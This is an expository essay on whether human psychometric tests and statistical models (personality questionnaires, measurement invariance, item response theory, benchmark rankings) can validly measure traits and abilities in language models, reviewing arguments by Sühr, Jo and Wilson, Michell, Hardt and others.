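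Sühr and colleagues argue that a score on a human test is no good reason to attribute a trait to a language model until someone has checked that the test works on models as it works on people. The comparison with a robot arm goes further than that. A robot arm has no pulse, but nobody has shown that language models lack reasoning ability or stable dispositions, and Sühr and colleagues concede that no one can prove a model has no personality. Their argument is easier to defend because it is about whether a test score is evidence of a trait, not whether the model has the trait.

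### A test and its population

Their main example is the Big Five Inventory-2 (BFI-2), a personality questionnaire of 60 statements, which people rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Psychologists make such a questionnaire roughly as follows:

1. They choose what to describe, in this case people's preferences and habits of behaviour.
2. They propose a few constructs that could account for it. The BFI-2 has five: open-mindedness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.
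3. They write items that should each reflect one construct, for a stated population. For the BFI-2, this is English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89.
4. They collect answers from a sample of that population.
5. They estimate by factor analysis how strongly each item reflects each construct, replace the weak items and collect answers again. They check the final choice on answers they had set aside, so that it doesn't merely fit accidents of the first sample.
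6. They score individuals from the same population and use the scores to predict what those people will do.

Someone who gives the BFI-2 to a language model starts at the sixth step. The questionnaire still produces five scores, because scoring is only arithmetic. But the estimates from the fifth step describe adults, not language models. Sühr and colleagues call this population mismatch. The same problem arises if a school gives young children the SAT, which is meant for older adolescents.

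They also describe a construct mismatch, which relates to the first two steps. The five traits summarise how people, who have bodies and social lives, differ from one another. Anxiety may have no counterpart in a language model, and models may differ from one another in ways that people don't. In that case, re-estimating the items on models' answers would not help, because the questionnaire would still measure the wrong traits.

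Population mismatch affects exams as well as questionnaires. Exam writers try out new questions on a pilot group to learn how hard they are, and using language models instead would be cheaper. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compared the answers of 18 models with those of human test-takers and found none of the models reliable enough to replace the pilot group. If models' answers don't predict how an exam will work on students, what examiners know about students is a poor guide to what the exam measures in models.

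The practical danger is that people will rely on predictions that hold only for humans. Sühr and colleagues give the example of the bar exam, which GPT-4 passed to wide publicity. They also mention three lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had invented. The lawyers misplaced their trust in the system, but the incident doesn't show that they trusted it because of an exam score.

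### Cheap confirmation

The psychologist Paul Meehl held that a theory earns support by surviving tests that it would probably fail if it were false. Sühr and colleagues apply this standard to a hypothetical study in which researchers give the BFI-2 to a model, find that its average scores don't differ significantly from people's, and conclude that the model has a human-like personality. Sühr and colleagues object that this study could hardly have come out otherwise.

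The questionnaire's scoring shows how easy this test is to pass. Some items are reversed, so that agreeing with "I am introverted" counts against extraversion. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual rule, which scores an answer s to a reversed item as 6 − s. A model that answers 4 to everything scores 4 on each ordinary item and 6 − 4 = 2 on each reversed one. If half the items for each trait are reversed, it averages 3 on every trait. In one reference sample of people, the averages on the five traits ran from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model looks like an ordinary person.

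Any constant answer c, not just 4, averages 3, because it scores c on half the items and 6 − c on the reverse-scored half. A model that picks answers at random will also average about 3. An unusual average would not have counted against the theory either, because the researchers could have said that the model has an unusual personality.

A better test compares the two kinds of item. If someone's answers reflect extraversion, the ordinary and reversed items should give similar scores after the conversion. The model that always answers 4 has a gap of 4 − 2 = 2 points, while the average gap in a sample of about a million people was close to zero. In the 2023 experiments, language models also tended to agree with opposite statements. But this check misses some cases too, such as a model that always answers 3 and so has no gap. To detect that, researchers have to examine whether the answers vary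 together as the theory of the five traits predicts.

### Measurement invariance

Psychometricians have a formal condition for a test to work in the same way in two groups. Let X be the answers to the test, ξ (the Greek letter xi) the level of the trait and g the group that a test-taker belongs to. F is the distribution of the answers, meaning how probable each possible set of answers is. The test is measurement invariant if, for every trait level and every group,

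F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

A test is invariant across groups if, once the tester knows someone's trait level, also knowing their group doesn't help predict their answers. The groups may still differ in their average level of the trait, but a Dane and a Portuguese who are equally extraverted must have the same chances of giving each answer.

To check the condition, researchers need a model of how the trait produces answers. The usual one for questionnaires treats the answer to item i as

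X = α + λξ + ε

where each item has its own α and λ. The intercept α is the average answer of someone at ξ = 0. The loading λ is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit, and ε is noise. The table applies this to the statement "I feel comfortable around people", with invented numbers for three groups.

| Group | α | λ | Average answer at ξ = 0 | Average answer at ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
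| People | 3.0 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Models with the same loading | 3.5 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Models with the same intercept | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

When the loadings are equal, a one-unit difference in the trait moves the answer by 0.8 in both groups. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* (Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) explains that researchers may then compare how the trait relates to other things. They could test, for instance, whether extraversion goes with talkativeness as strongly in models as in people. Comparing averages also requires equal intercepts. In the second row the intercepts differ, so the models answer half a point higher than people with the same extraversion. If the loadings differ, as in the third row, neither comparison is safe, because a gap of 0.2 points between two models represents the same difference in extraversion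 as a gap of 0.8 between two people.

Researchers test this by fitting the equation to both groups, letting all the numbers differ between them. They then force the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts as well. If a restriction makes the equation fit the answers clearly worse, they reject that level of invariance.

Sühr and colleagues examine one questionnaire item, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, which should reflect open-mindedness. Among 470 people, the item's standardised loading on that trait was 0.60. When GPT-4 completed the questionnaire 100 times, with a setting that leaves its answers partly random, the loading was 0.25. Squaring a standardised loading gives the share of the variance in answers that the trait accounts for, so open-mindedness accounted for 36% of the variance among people and about 6% among GPT-4's answers.

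This is a weak test of whether the item works on language models in general. The 470 people had different personalities, but the 100 questionnaires came from one model and differed only by chance. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time on 18 of the items, so Sühr and colleagues had to leave those out. If one person filled in the BFI-2 on 100 days, the answers would vary with mood, and there is no reason to expect that variation to reproduce the five traits either. The 2023 experiments created variety by assigning the models personas, but the human pattern did not appear there either.

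A failure of invariance doesn't by itself set models apart from people. Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) note in *Measurement Invariance* that the strict forms rarely hold between human groups. In one study they describe, researchers could not compare soldiers' posttraumatic stress before and after deployment to Afghanistan or Iraq, because the items no longer worked in the same way. Zercher and colleagues examined three survey questions about concern for other people and for nature, using answers from 173,071 Europeans in 15 countries over six rounds. The exact test allowed them to compare averages across only 37 of the 90 groups, one per country in each round. A more lenient test, which tolerates small differences in loadings and intercepts, allowed them to compare 73. In earlier rounds of the same survey, the loadings had been equal across most countries, but the intercepts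 had not. In the GPT-4 example, invariance fails at the loadings, which is more serious.

Some psychometricians doubt that invariance deserves so much weight. Robitzsch (2023), in *To Check or Not to Check?*, argues that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for validity. It is not sufficient because the check misses anything that affects all items alike. Suppose that leaked questions raise models' expected score on each item by λδ, where δ is the same for every item. Then

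(α + λδ) + λξ = α + λ(ξ + δ)

Models with an unfair advantage on a test would give answers identical to those of models with more of the trait it measures, so no analysis of the answers alone can distinguish the two cases.

Robitzsch considers invariance unnecessary because a comparison can be about a fixed set of items. If six questions about self-image work differently for men and women, the gap on those six still exists, even though another six might show a different gap. This only partly answers Sühr and colleagues, who object to conclusions about a trait that extends beyond the questions asked. It justifies reporting that a model answered more of an exam's questions correctly than most candidates did, but not drawing conclusions about such a trait.

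### Correlated benchmarks and training compute

Sühr and colleagues also apply the objection to benchmarks, using an invented example called IntelliBench. Its makers write multiple-choice questions that even experts find hard and claim that it measures general artificial intelligence. As evidence, they show that models with high scores on other intelligence benchmarks also do well on theirs.

This is a small nomological network of the kind Cronbach and Meehl recommended, but every part of it depends on the same assumption. If the older benchmarks don't measure intelligence, the new one's agreement with them counts against it. The correlation does suggest that the benchmarks have something in common. Sühr and colleagues point out that this could be training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, which grows with the model's size and the quantity of training data.

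Scores on two benchmarks can correlate strongly just because both rise with training compute. If each correlates 0.9 with compute and they have nothing else in common, they will correlate 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with each other, which looks like strong agreement between two measures of intelligence. A shared factor of this kind could also explain much of the evidence that adopters of psychometric methods cite. For example, rankings on two mathematics benchmarks agree more closely when item response theory replaces plain accuracy. That would happen if item response theory gave a better estimate of whatever the benchmarks share, whether or not that is mathematical ability.

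Comparing models with equal training compute would help, but it wouldn't settle whether the scores measure intelligence. Even if the correlation disappeared among those models, intelligence could still be the link between compute and scores, because more compute may make models more intelligent, as schooling improves children's reading. A reading exam isn't invalid just because its scores rise with years of school. Sühr and colleagues therefore ask researchers who use the word "intelligence" to show that the scores relate to the things that go with intelligence in people. Otherwise, researchers could define machine intelligence as training compute, a clear definition that would mislead anyone who took the word in its ordinary sense.

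### Individuals, populations and constructs

Sühr and colleagues reject using human tests on AI systems but keep factor analysis, nomological networks and the 2014 *Standards*. They suggest the *Standards* as a model for rules on making benchmarks. They also accept leaderboards as rankings. For tests meant to measure something in AI systems, they list several questions that researchers would have to answer first.

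One question, which Wang and colleagues also raised, is whether a language model is an individual or a population. A developer who compares two models on a benchmark treats each as an individual, while a researcher who compares the spread of one model's answers with the spread of opinion in a country treats the model as a population. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) points out that the choice matters because nobody can validate a test on a single individual. Validation depends on comparing individuals to see whether differences in the trait go with differences in the answers.

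In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) count each model as one test-taker and variation among its repeated answers as error. They had ten models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant or how moral each word is, and repeated every rating five times. They then split the variation in ratings into four parts: the ratings the models share for each word, each model's tendency to rate words high or low in general, its departures from the other models on particular words, and noise between repetitions. On average, the shared ratings accounted for 32.1% of the variance and the departures on particular words for 16.9%. This approach separates what is distinctive about a model's ratings of particular words from its general tendency to give high ratings, which a total score on a questionnaire mixes together. The study leaves open whether these differences predict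 how the models behave in use.

Another difficulty is that ten models are not a sample of any clear population. When Sühr and colleagues wrote, one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were variants of a few originals and some were specialised for programming. Calibrating a test on such a list is like calibrating an exam on several thousand members of a few large families. New models also differ from old ones, so even a good sample goes out of date. Sühr and colleagues suggest that AI evaluation may need forms of measurement that don't require a fixed population, but they don't say what these would be.

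Critics also ask which constructs suit AI systems, and recommend starting from the ways models' behaviour actually varies. Wang and colleagues suggest confabulation, the production of false statements without intent to deceive. In people it occurs mainly with certain neurological conditions, so measuring it in a general personality questionnaire would be of little use. But it is common in language models and matters to almost every user.

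Establishing a construct can take a long time. Psychologists proposed in 1974 that people have a working memory as well as a short-term memory, and in 1999 they were still gathering evidence that the two are distinct. AI researchers can check more easily whether a trait causes the answers, as the definition by Borsboom and colleagues requires, because they can experiment on their test-takers. They can give a model the same question with the options in another order, or train all the models on the same material before a test so that none has a head start. But a test isn't valid just because it was written for AI systems. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a test made for language models, and the models' accounts of themselves still didn't match their behaviour.

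### The adopters' reply

Most of this does not count against the adopters' main proposal, and Wang and colleagues had given much the same warning in 2023. They noted that reversing the order of a questionnaire's items, which people would hardly notice, can substantially change a language model's answers. They also warned that an indicator may lose its meaning when applied to AI. Some intelligence tests measure speed because quick thinking goes with intelligence in people, but small language models are usually faster than large ones, and nobody takes that as a sign of greater intelligence.

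Some adopters are less careful. Zhuang and colleagues avoid the population mismatch for ability items by using models' own answers, but one human format they suggest asks which activity a model likes most, with relaxing on the beach as an option. A model's answer would be hard to interpret. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) found that 17 models' scores on human tests of sexism, racism and morality did not match their behaviour in realistic tasks.

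The two sides do disagree about comparisons between models. Zhuang and colleagues expect item properties estimated on some models to hold for others. Sühr and colleagues reply that invariance can fail here too. If a developer trains a model further on legal texts, its MMLU score will rise because the benchmark has many law questions, but that doesn't mean its general intelligence has risen. Supporters of psychometric methods could respond by estimating legal knowledge separately, but they would then have to give up the single score.

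Models can also still be compared with people. Sühr and colleagues themselves say that comparing results on human tests can offer valuable insights into what models can do, and a claim about performance on a particular exam does not assume that models and people share a trait.

The simplest item response model places people and AI models on one scale of ability by assuming that each question is equally hard for a person and a machine of the same skill. *Do great minds think alike?* (2024), which fits people and question-answering systems together, treats a single scale as too limited for telling such different test-takers apart and uses a model with several dimensions instead. Wang and colleagues recommend checking each item for differential item functioning, by comparing how people and models of equal ability do on it. But someone must first decide which items are fair enough to establish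 that the abilities are equal, and Robitzsch argues that the data can't settle this.

Chollet, whose visual puzzles require little acquired knowledge, also proposed that a test for both people and machines should not reward advantages unrelated to intelligence, such as a machine's fast reactions. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 lecture, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recommends the methods that psychologists use with babies and animals, who can't be assumed to think like adults either. Her group asked people and three AI models to solve simple visual puzzles and state the rule behind each one. When they solved a puzzle, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. Some of the models' other rules relied on the numbers that stood for colours in the text version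 of the puzzles, which people never saw.

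## The case that AI errors break the assumptions of psychometric models

Developers can avoid the population mismatch that Sühr and colleagues describe by writing new questions for language models and calibrating those questions on the models' answers. But the statistical models that turn the answers into scores still come from research on people, and they include assumptions about how test-takers make errors. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that AI systems systematically violate those assumptions.

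Jo and Wilson begin with a test that has a clear purpose. A hospital that tests a program for detecting a rare disease knows what the program should do, so it can count the cases found and the false alarms. It also knows that accuracy alone can mislead, because if one patient in a thousand has the disease, a program that never diagnoses it is right 99.9% of the time. General benchmarks have a less clear purpose. One MMLU-Pro question may call on factual recall, command of language and several kinds of reasoning, so a single percentage doesn't show which of them improved. Jo and Wilson conclude that anyone who treats such a score as evidence of capability is relying on a theory of what capability is, usually without stating it.

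### Random and systematic error

As in classical test theory, errors in item response theory average out to zero and are unrelated to ability. Suppose that a model passes an item with probability P, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and call the difference between its score and P the error. The average error is

P(1 − P) + (1 − P)(0 − P) = 0

This calculation uses no facts about real test-takers. It holds if the answers follow the curve. Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems' answers depart from it, because wording, settings and context push them in a consistent direction. They extend the classical equation to include these effects:

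φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here φᵢ is the model's score on item i, θᵢ is its capability on that item, and εᵢ is random noise. The term s(xᵢ) is the effect of the item's wording, r(h) is the effect of settings, such as how much randomness the developer allows in the answers, and g(c) is the effect of context, such as instructions that come before the question. The dots stand for anything else that shifts scores systematically.

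As evidence, Jo and Wilson cite studies in which models' answers changed with formatting, distracting details or the order of the options. Errors can also depend on the surrounding task. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) found that models often put an invalid step into a formal proof but rejected the same step when judging it on its own. Arkoudas and Batzoglou still fitted item response curves to their results.

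Classical test theory is harder to violate than Jo and Wilson suggest. Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) concede in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, a defence of psychometrics, that nobody can test the theory, because it defines the true score as the average over imagined repetitions. Errors therefore average zero by definition, for AI systems as for people. The effect of a question's wording is part of the error if the wording varies between repetitions. If the wording stays the same, the effect is part of the true score, like the sports fans' advantage on a reading exam full of sports passages. The inference from the true score to capability can still be wrong. This is a problem for people's scores too, and the case against AI systems is that it is worse for theirs.

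### One wording per question

Most benchmarks contain only one phrasing of each question. Suppose that a model answers one question correctly in 70% of many attempts. Its capability on that question could be 70% if the wording has no effect, 75% if the wording lowers its score by 5 points, or 65% if the wording raises it by 5. More attempts would measure the 70% more precisely but would not separate capability from the effect of the wording. Statisticians call such a quantity unidentifiable, because different values of it would produce exactly the same data.

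Jo and Wilson argue that wording effects may not cancel over a whole benchmark, because the same people, or the same automated process, usually write all the items. The phrasings therefore share a style, and their effects can all shift scores in the same direction. If the effects instead averaged zero and were unrelated from one question to the next, they would mostly cancel. Effects of about 5 points per item would then typically leave the average over 1,000 items off by 5/√1000, or 0.16 points.

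Take a model with 70% accuracy on 1,000 items. The sampling error, which comes from having drawn these items rather than others, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1000) = 0.0145

or about 1.5 points. A developer would report a 95% interval of roughly 67% to 73%. Now suppose that the model would have scored 75% over the full range of ordinary phrasings, and that the benchmark's prompt format costs it 5 points. With 100,000 items in the same format, the sampling error falls to 0.14 points and the interval narrows to between 69.7% and 70.3%. The 5-point shift is as large as before, so the bigger benchmark only makes the developer more confident in the wrong number.

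In Jo and Wilson's data, models' scores on the original phrasing differed by up to 15 points from their average over rephrasings. On a rhyming task, the original phrasing helped some models and hurt others. Uneven shifts like these can change the models' ranking, which a shift that affected every model equally would not do.

Jo and Wilson suggest averaging over several phrasings of each question. As the number of phrasings grows, the average converges on capability plus any bias the new phrasings share. They state that this bias will be smaller than the original phrasing's if the new phrasings are closer to the natural range. That doesn't follow, because closeness only limits how large the bias can be, and the original phrasing might have had little bias by luck. They accept that nobody can know the full range of natural phrasings, and treat rephrasing as a check on whether a result is stable.

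### What a high score means

Jo and Wilson compare five theories of capability, all developed for people. A high score means something different in each.

| Theory | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|
| Classical test theory | A high average on this set of items |
| Item response theory | A high position on a continuous scale of ability, given the items' properties |
| Skill-mastery models | Mastery of particular skills that the researchers have named |
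| Skill networks | Probable mastery of those skills, judged partly from related skills |
| Response-time models | Ability together with the speed or effort behind the answers |

Skill-mastery models, also called cognitive diagnostic models, treat each skill as something a test-taker either has or lacks. For example, the item 3 + 4 − 1 requires addition and subtraction. Researchers estimate a slip probability, the chance of a wrong answer despite having the required skills, and a guess probability, the chance of a right answer without all of them. If the slip probability is 10% and the guess probability is 20%, a test-taker with both skills answers correctly 90% of the time, and one who can only add answers correctly 20% of the time.

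That calculation assumes that an item requires all the skills it tests. For problems that can be solved in several ways, researchers can instead assume that any one of the skills is enough. A model that keeps failing a two-skill item probably lacks at least one of the skills if the item requires both, but probably lacks both if either is enough.

Skill networks add links between skills, so poor performance on addition also lowers the estimate for a skill that builds on it. Response-time models work less well for machines because a person's delay reflects deliberation, while a language model's depends largely on hardware and network traffic. For models that can vary how long they reason, Jo and Wilson propose measuring the computation used instead. The estimate then describes a model's typical effort, whereas the human version describes a person's speed.

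Using plain accuracy to measure ability also assumes that every item separates strong AI models from weak ones equally well (has the same discrimination). Truong and Koyejo (2025) explain in *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook, that the number of correct answers contains all the information about ability only under the Rasch model, the simplest item response model, in which items differ in difficulty but not in discrimination.

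To see how much the choice of theory matters, Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on eight tasks. Four were simple word tasks, such as choosing which of two words has more letters. The others were reasoning tasks, such as recognising sarcasm or judging whether an argument is valid. They worded each question 20 ways and analysed the answers under every theory except response time.

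Rankings by accuracy and by item response ability mostly agreed. With fewer questions, the ability estimates separated some models that accuracy could not. One Qwen model was equally accurate on the sarcasm task and a task about word categories, but its estimated ability was lower on sarcasm. Jo and Wilson attribute this to the category items being harder, which can only mean harder for these seven models, a very small calibration sample.

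The skill estimates differed more. For every model, Jo and Wilson themselves drew the map linking each task to the skills it supposedly requires. In the skill-mastery map, only weak social reasoning could explain poor film recommendations. The network's map also included world knowledge, so some of those failures could be attributed to ignorance of films, and the network's estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher. It is impossible to tell from the answers alone which map is right.

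The experiment supports the claim that a score depends on a theory, because the same answers led to different conclusions. It is weaker evidence that psychometric models fail on AI systems. Jo and Wilson had adapted every theory to allow for wording effects, and they don't say that any of them is the correct one. They ask evaluators to state and justify their choices on an "Evaluation Card".

### Local independence and dimensionality

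The formal name for item response theory's requirement that items be related only through ability is local independence. Among test-takers of equal ability, the answer to one item must give no information about the answer to another:

P(X₁, X₂ | θ) = P(X₁ | θ) × P(X₂ | θ)

On a human exam, the assumption can fail if one question gives away the answer to another, or if a tired student does badly on the whole last page. Language models usually answer each benchmark question in a fresh session, with no memory of the others. In a footnote, Jo and Wilson set the assumption aside because AI systems typically satisfy it.

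This is reasonable for a single model. If it has a fixed chance of passing each item, its answers in separate sessions are like separate coin tosses. But local independence concerns all models with the same ability, and they can have different strengths. Suppose that two items present their data in tables, and that half the models at θ = 0 read tables well and pass each item 90% of the time, while the other half pass each 10% of the time. Taken together, these models pass each item half the time, so under local independence 25% of them would pass both. The actual figure is

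0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41

or 41%, although no model remembers one question while answering the other. Jo and Wilson's own argument, that items share a style which helps some models and hurts others, implies dependence of just this kind.

The example also violates one-dimensionality, the assumption that the items depend on a single ability. These items also depend on the ability to read tables, and a statistical model that included this ability would restore independence. Truong and Koyejo write that benchmarks are rarely homogeneous. Two AI models may have the same average score because one reasons well and recalls facts poorly, while the other does the reverse. They therefore also use statistical models with several abilities, in which each item has a separate weight for each ability. They also mention a more radical alternative, in which no common ability causes the answers, skills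 support one another directly, and the score only summarises them. Researchers often can't tell from the data which account is true.

Yen's Q3, the usual check for dependence, measures the gap between each test-taker's actual and predicted result on each item, then correlates the gaps for two items across all test-takers. According to *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), which applies the Rasch model to a university test, researchers commonly examine pairs above 0.2. The two items in the table would score 0.64. When Li and colleagues ran this check on benchmark data, they found few suspicious pairs and thought these probably shared a template or topic.

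*The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025), which applies similar models to university grades, explains that a low Q3 is necessary for local independence but doesn't guarantee it. Q3 can reveal a cluster of related items but not an effect shared by the whole benchmark. If every item used tables, for example, the fitted θ would include table reading and the correlation would disappear.

Stanford University's *Conclusion*, the final chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, reports that Rasch and two-parameter models fit AI benchmark data well, yet the effects of prompts and of differences between human graders are often larger than the differences between AI models. Both findings may hold because the curves can fit well even when the ability estimate is wrong. A prompt format that hurts a model equally on every item looks like lower ability, just as leaked questions look like higher ability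 in Robitzsch's example.

### Whether ability is a quantity

The psychologist Joel Michell raised an older objection, about tests for people, that would apply even if all these assumptions held. In *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* (2000), he charged that psychometricians had never critically tested the hypothesis that psychological attributes are quantities. He called this pathological because they had also failed to acknowledge that they hadn't tested it.

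An attribute can have an order without being a quantity. Runners finish a race first, second and third, but these places don't show whether the gaps between them were equal. Length is a quantity because lengths can be added as well as ordered, so one length can be exactly twice another. Ranking AI models requires only an order, but claiming that one model improved twice as much as another requires the measured attribute to be a quantity.

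The Rasch model can rank AI systems by ability (θ), but their answers can't show that the intervals between them are equal. Each additional unit of θ multiplies the odds of passing any item by about 2.7, so systems at 0, 1 and 2 look equally spaced. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, rewrites the model with e^θ in place of θ. On that scale, the same three systems are at 1, 2.7 and 7.4. Their order is the same, but the upper gap is now 2.7 times the lower one. Every predicted probability is unchanged, so no set of answers could favour one scale over the other.

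The choice of ability scale affects claims about AI progress. Stanford University's chapter reports that estimated ability (θ) rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. On the e^θ scale, the same results would form a steepening curve.

Michell gives several reasons why a good fit is weak evidence of a quantity. One is that test makers usually discard items that fit badly, and if they discard enough, they can make almost any model fit. Li and colleagues also discarded some items before fitting their curves.

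Michell also describes a paradox about error. If testers could remove every influence on the answers except ability, a test-taker would pass every item up to their level and fail every harder one. Test-takers at 1.0 and 1.5 would give identical answers to items at 0 and 2, so the tester would learn nothing about the distance between their abilities. With error, they pass the easier item 73% and 82% of the time respectively, and the tester can calculate the distance from those rates. Better control makes measurements more precise in other sciences, but here it would leave only an order. This suggests to Michell that the distances may be products of the error.

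AI systems make the role of error harder to interpret. Truong and Koyejo note that models often give the same answer every time when their randomness setting is zero. A 73% chance of success must then describe variation among items or among models that the formula treats as alike, rather than one model's repeated attempts at an item.

A direct test would need different comparisons. Suppose Ann is abler than Ben, and one item is harder than another. Knowing only these orderings, we can't tell whether Ann is more likely to pass the hard item than Ben is to pass the easy one. That depends on whether the gap between the people is larger than the gap between the items. If ability is a quantity, many such comparisons must be consistent with one another, and Michell wanted psychometricians to check that they are. But he considered these checks second best to a psychological theory that explained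 what it would mean for one item to require twice as much ability as another.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh reply as realists, who hold that an attribute exists independently of attempts to measure it. They concede Michell's point about classical test theory but not about item response theory. Users of item response theory propose that a quantity underlies the answers, derive predictions and often reject the model when the predictions fail. They can test the proposal only together with others, such as one-dimensionality and the shape of the curve, but Borsboom and Mellenbergh argue that scientists never test a hypothesis by itself. Michell answered in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* (Michell, 2004) that his charge was against psychometricians, not their models, and that Borsboom and Mellenbergh's appeal to scientific practice relied on a misreading of the philosopher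 Pierre Duhem.

Michell later argued that abilities are probably not quantities, because hard mathematics items require different knowledge and strategies from easy ones, not more of the same thing. Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, objects that Michell treats mathematical ability as a mere collection of capacities. On that view, levels of ability couldn't even be ordered, since two students can each solve a problem that the other can't. The same is true of two language models. Psychometricians can instead treat ability as a theoretical attribute that helps to explain those capacities, much as physicists came to treat temperature. But physicists worked for a long time to justify the temperature scale, by connecting it with other quantities and making successful predictions. Larroulet Philippi leaves the equivalent work to those who are optimistic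 about measuring human attributes, and AI researchers who treat θ as a quantity have the same task.

Another reply is pragmatic and doesn't depend on whether ability is really a quantity. Michell cites the psychometrician Susan Embretson, who accepts that psychological attributes have no natural unit. She defends the Rasch scale because, when the model fits, a given distance on it always corresponds to the same change in the odds of solving an item. Michell answers that usefulness is no reason to believe that the attribute is a quantity. Truong and Koyejo choose models pragmatically, using a simple one when it fits adequately and a more complex one when it doesn't. That may be enough for an adaptive test, which uses θ only to choose items and predict answers, but not to establish that AI ability is growing at a steady rate.

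## The case for using benchmarks only to rank and predict

Michell's objection still allows tests to rank test-takers, and some researchers think a benchmark only has to rank systems. They think a developer can find out which of two systems is better without a theory of the trait behind the scores. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends rankings this way in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Others care more about whether scores predict what a system will do later.

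### Stable rankings

Hardt describes a benchmark as a competition. The organisers split examples into a training set and a test set. Entrants may use the training set however they like, and the organisers rank the resulting models on the test set. Sühr and colleagues report that Hardt's iron rule of machine-learning research is that any method is acceptable if it improves the score. The rule lets people from other fields contribute, because they don't have to convince anyone of their theories.

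Hardt accepts most of the complaints about benchmarks, including that developers game them and that results transfer poorly to the real world. But he is puzzled that benchmarks worked at all. Statisticians advise researchers to lock the test set away, because anyone who keeps adjusting a model to the same test will end up fitting it to chance features of that test, but machine-learning researchers put their test sets on the internet and reused them for years.

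Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked whether the reuse had done harm. They rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes, by drawing new images from the original sources and following the original labelling instructions. Then they ran models from a decade of research on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. In percentages, the new scores followed the old ones closely along two straight lines:

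CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

A rising line keeps the models in the same order. On CIFAR-10, models that scored 90% and 95% on the old images would score about 79% and 88% on the new ones, so the better model's lead would grow from 5 points to about 9. If developers had only been fitting quirks of the old test, the later models would have lost much of their lead. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the models' ImageNet accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels.

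Accuracy dropped 11 points on the new ImageNet images because it depends on how people chose the images, which is a systematic effect. With 10,000 images, sampling error is at most about one point, far too little to explain the drop. Sühr and colleagues conclude that the accuracy figures are essentially meaningless because small random fluctuations easily change them, but that reason doesn't fit this evidence.

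The models in the ImageNet comparison scored between 21% and 83% on the original images. This wide spread makes the ranking easier to reproduce, just as an exam ranks a mixed-ability year group more reliably than a selective one. The top models had close scores, and their order changed on the new images. The first model dropped to third and the fourth rose to first, although both scored 72.2%.

*ImageNot* (2024) used a harder test of stability, a dataset of noisy web images that was similar to ImageNet in size but otherwise as different as possible. According to Hardt, the main model designs of the ImageNet era ranked in the same order when trained from scratch on this dataset as they had on ImageNet.

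Rankings also survive errors that would spoil a measurement. Suppose that every label in a yes-or-no test has the same chance e of being wrong, whatever the models answer. A model with a true accuracy of a then scores

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

If 10% of the labels are wrong, models with true accuracies of 80% and 70% score 74% and 66%. Both scores are too low, but they still rank the models correctly. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, by Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, concludes that organisers with unreliable annotators should collect only one label for each example. Someone who wanted each label to be correct would collect several per example and compare them.

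### Models with different training

Sühr and colleagues reply to Hardt that rankings are stable only when all the competitors learned from the same training set, which was true for ImageNet but isn't for language models. It isn't true for people either, so the stability of model rankings is no reason to expect a model that beats people on one task to beat them on the next.

Hardt largely agrees. Developers train language models on huge collections of web text, and outsiders can't tell how much of it resembles a given test. The weaker of two models may score higher because it was trained on more text like the test.

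With two colleagues, Hardt tried to remove this advantage. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ran 61 open models on 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings by Kendall's τ (tau):

τ = 1 − 2 × (share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in opposite orders)

The average τ was 0.52, so two benchmarks typically put 24% of model pairs in opposite orders. Even the two mathematics benchmarks had a τ of only 0.55. When the researchers fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's own training examples before testing it, the average rose to 0.76, or 12% of pairs in opposite orders, and the two mathematics benchmarks reached 0.84. For comparison, *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for programs that learn from tables of data, estimates that two independent collections of 54 datasets would put 7% of pairs in opposite orders.

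The new ranking orders models by what the researchers call model potential, meaning how well each model does after extra training. That helps a company that plans to fine-tune a model, but one that will use a model without further training still needs the old ranking. The method also requires access to the models' internal parameters, which the developers of the strongest models usually keep private. And it relies on a measurement argument. Zhang and colleagues identified an influence on scores that was unrelated to what they wanted to compare, which Messick would have called construct-irrelevant variance. After they removed it, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variance.

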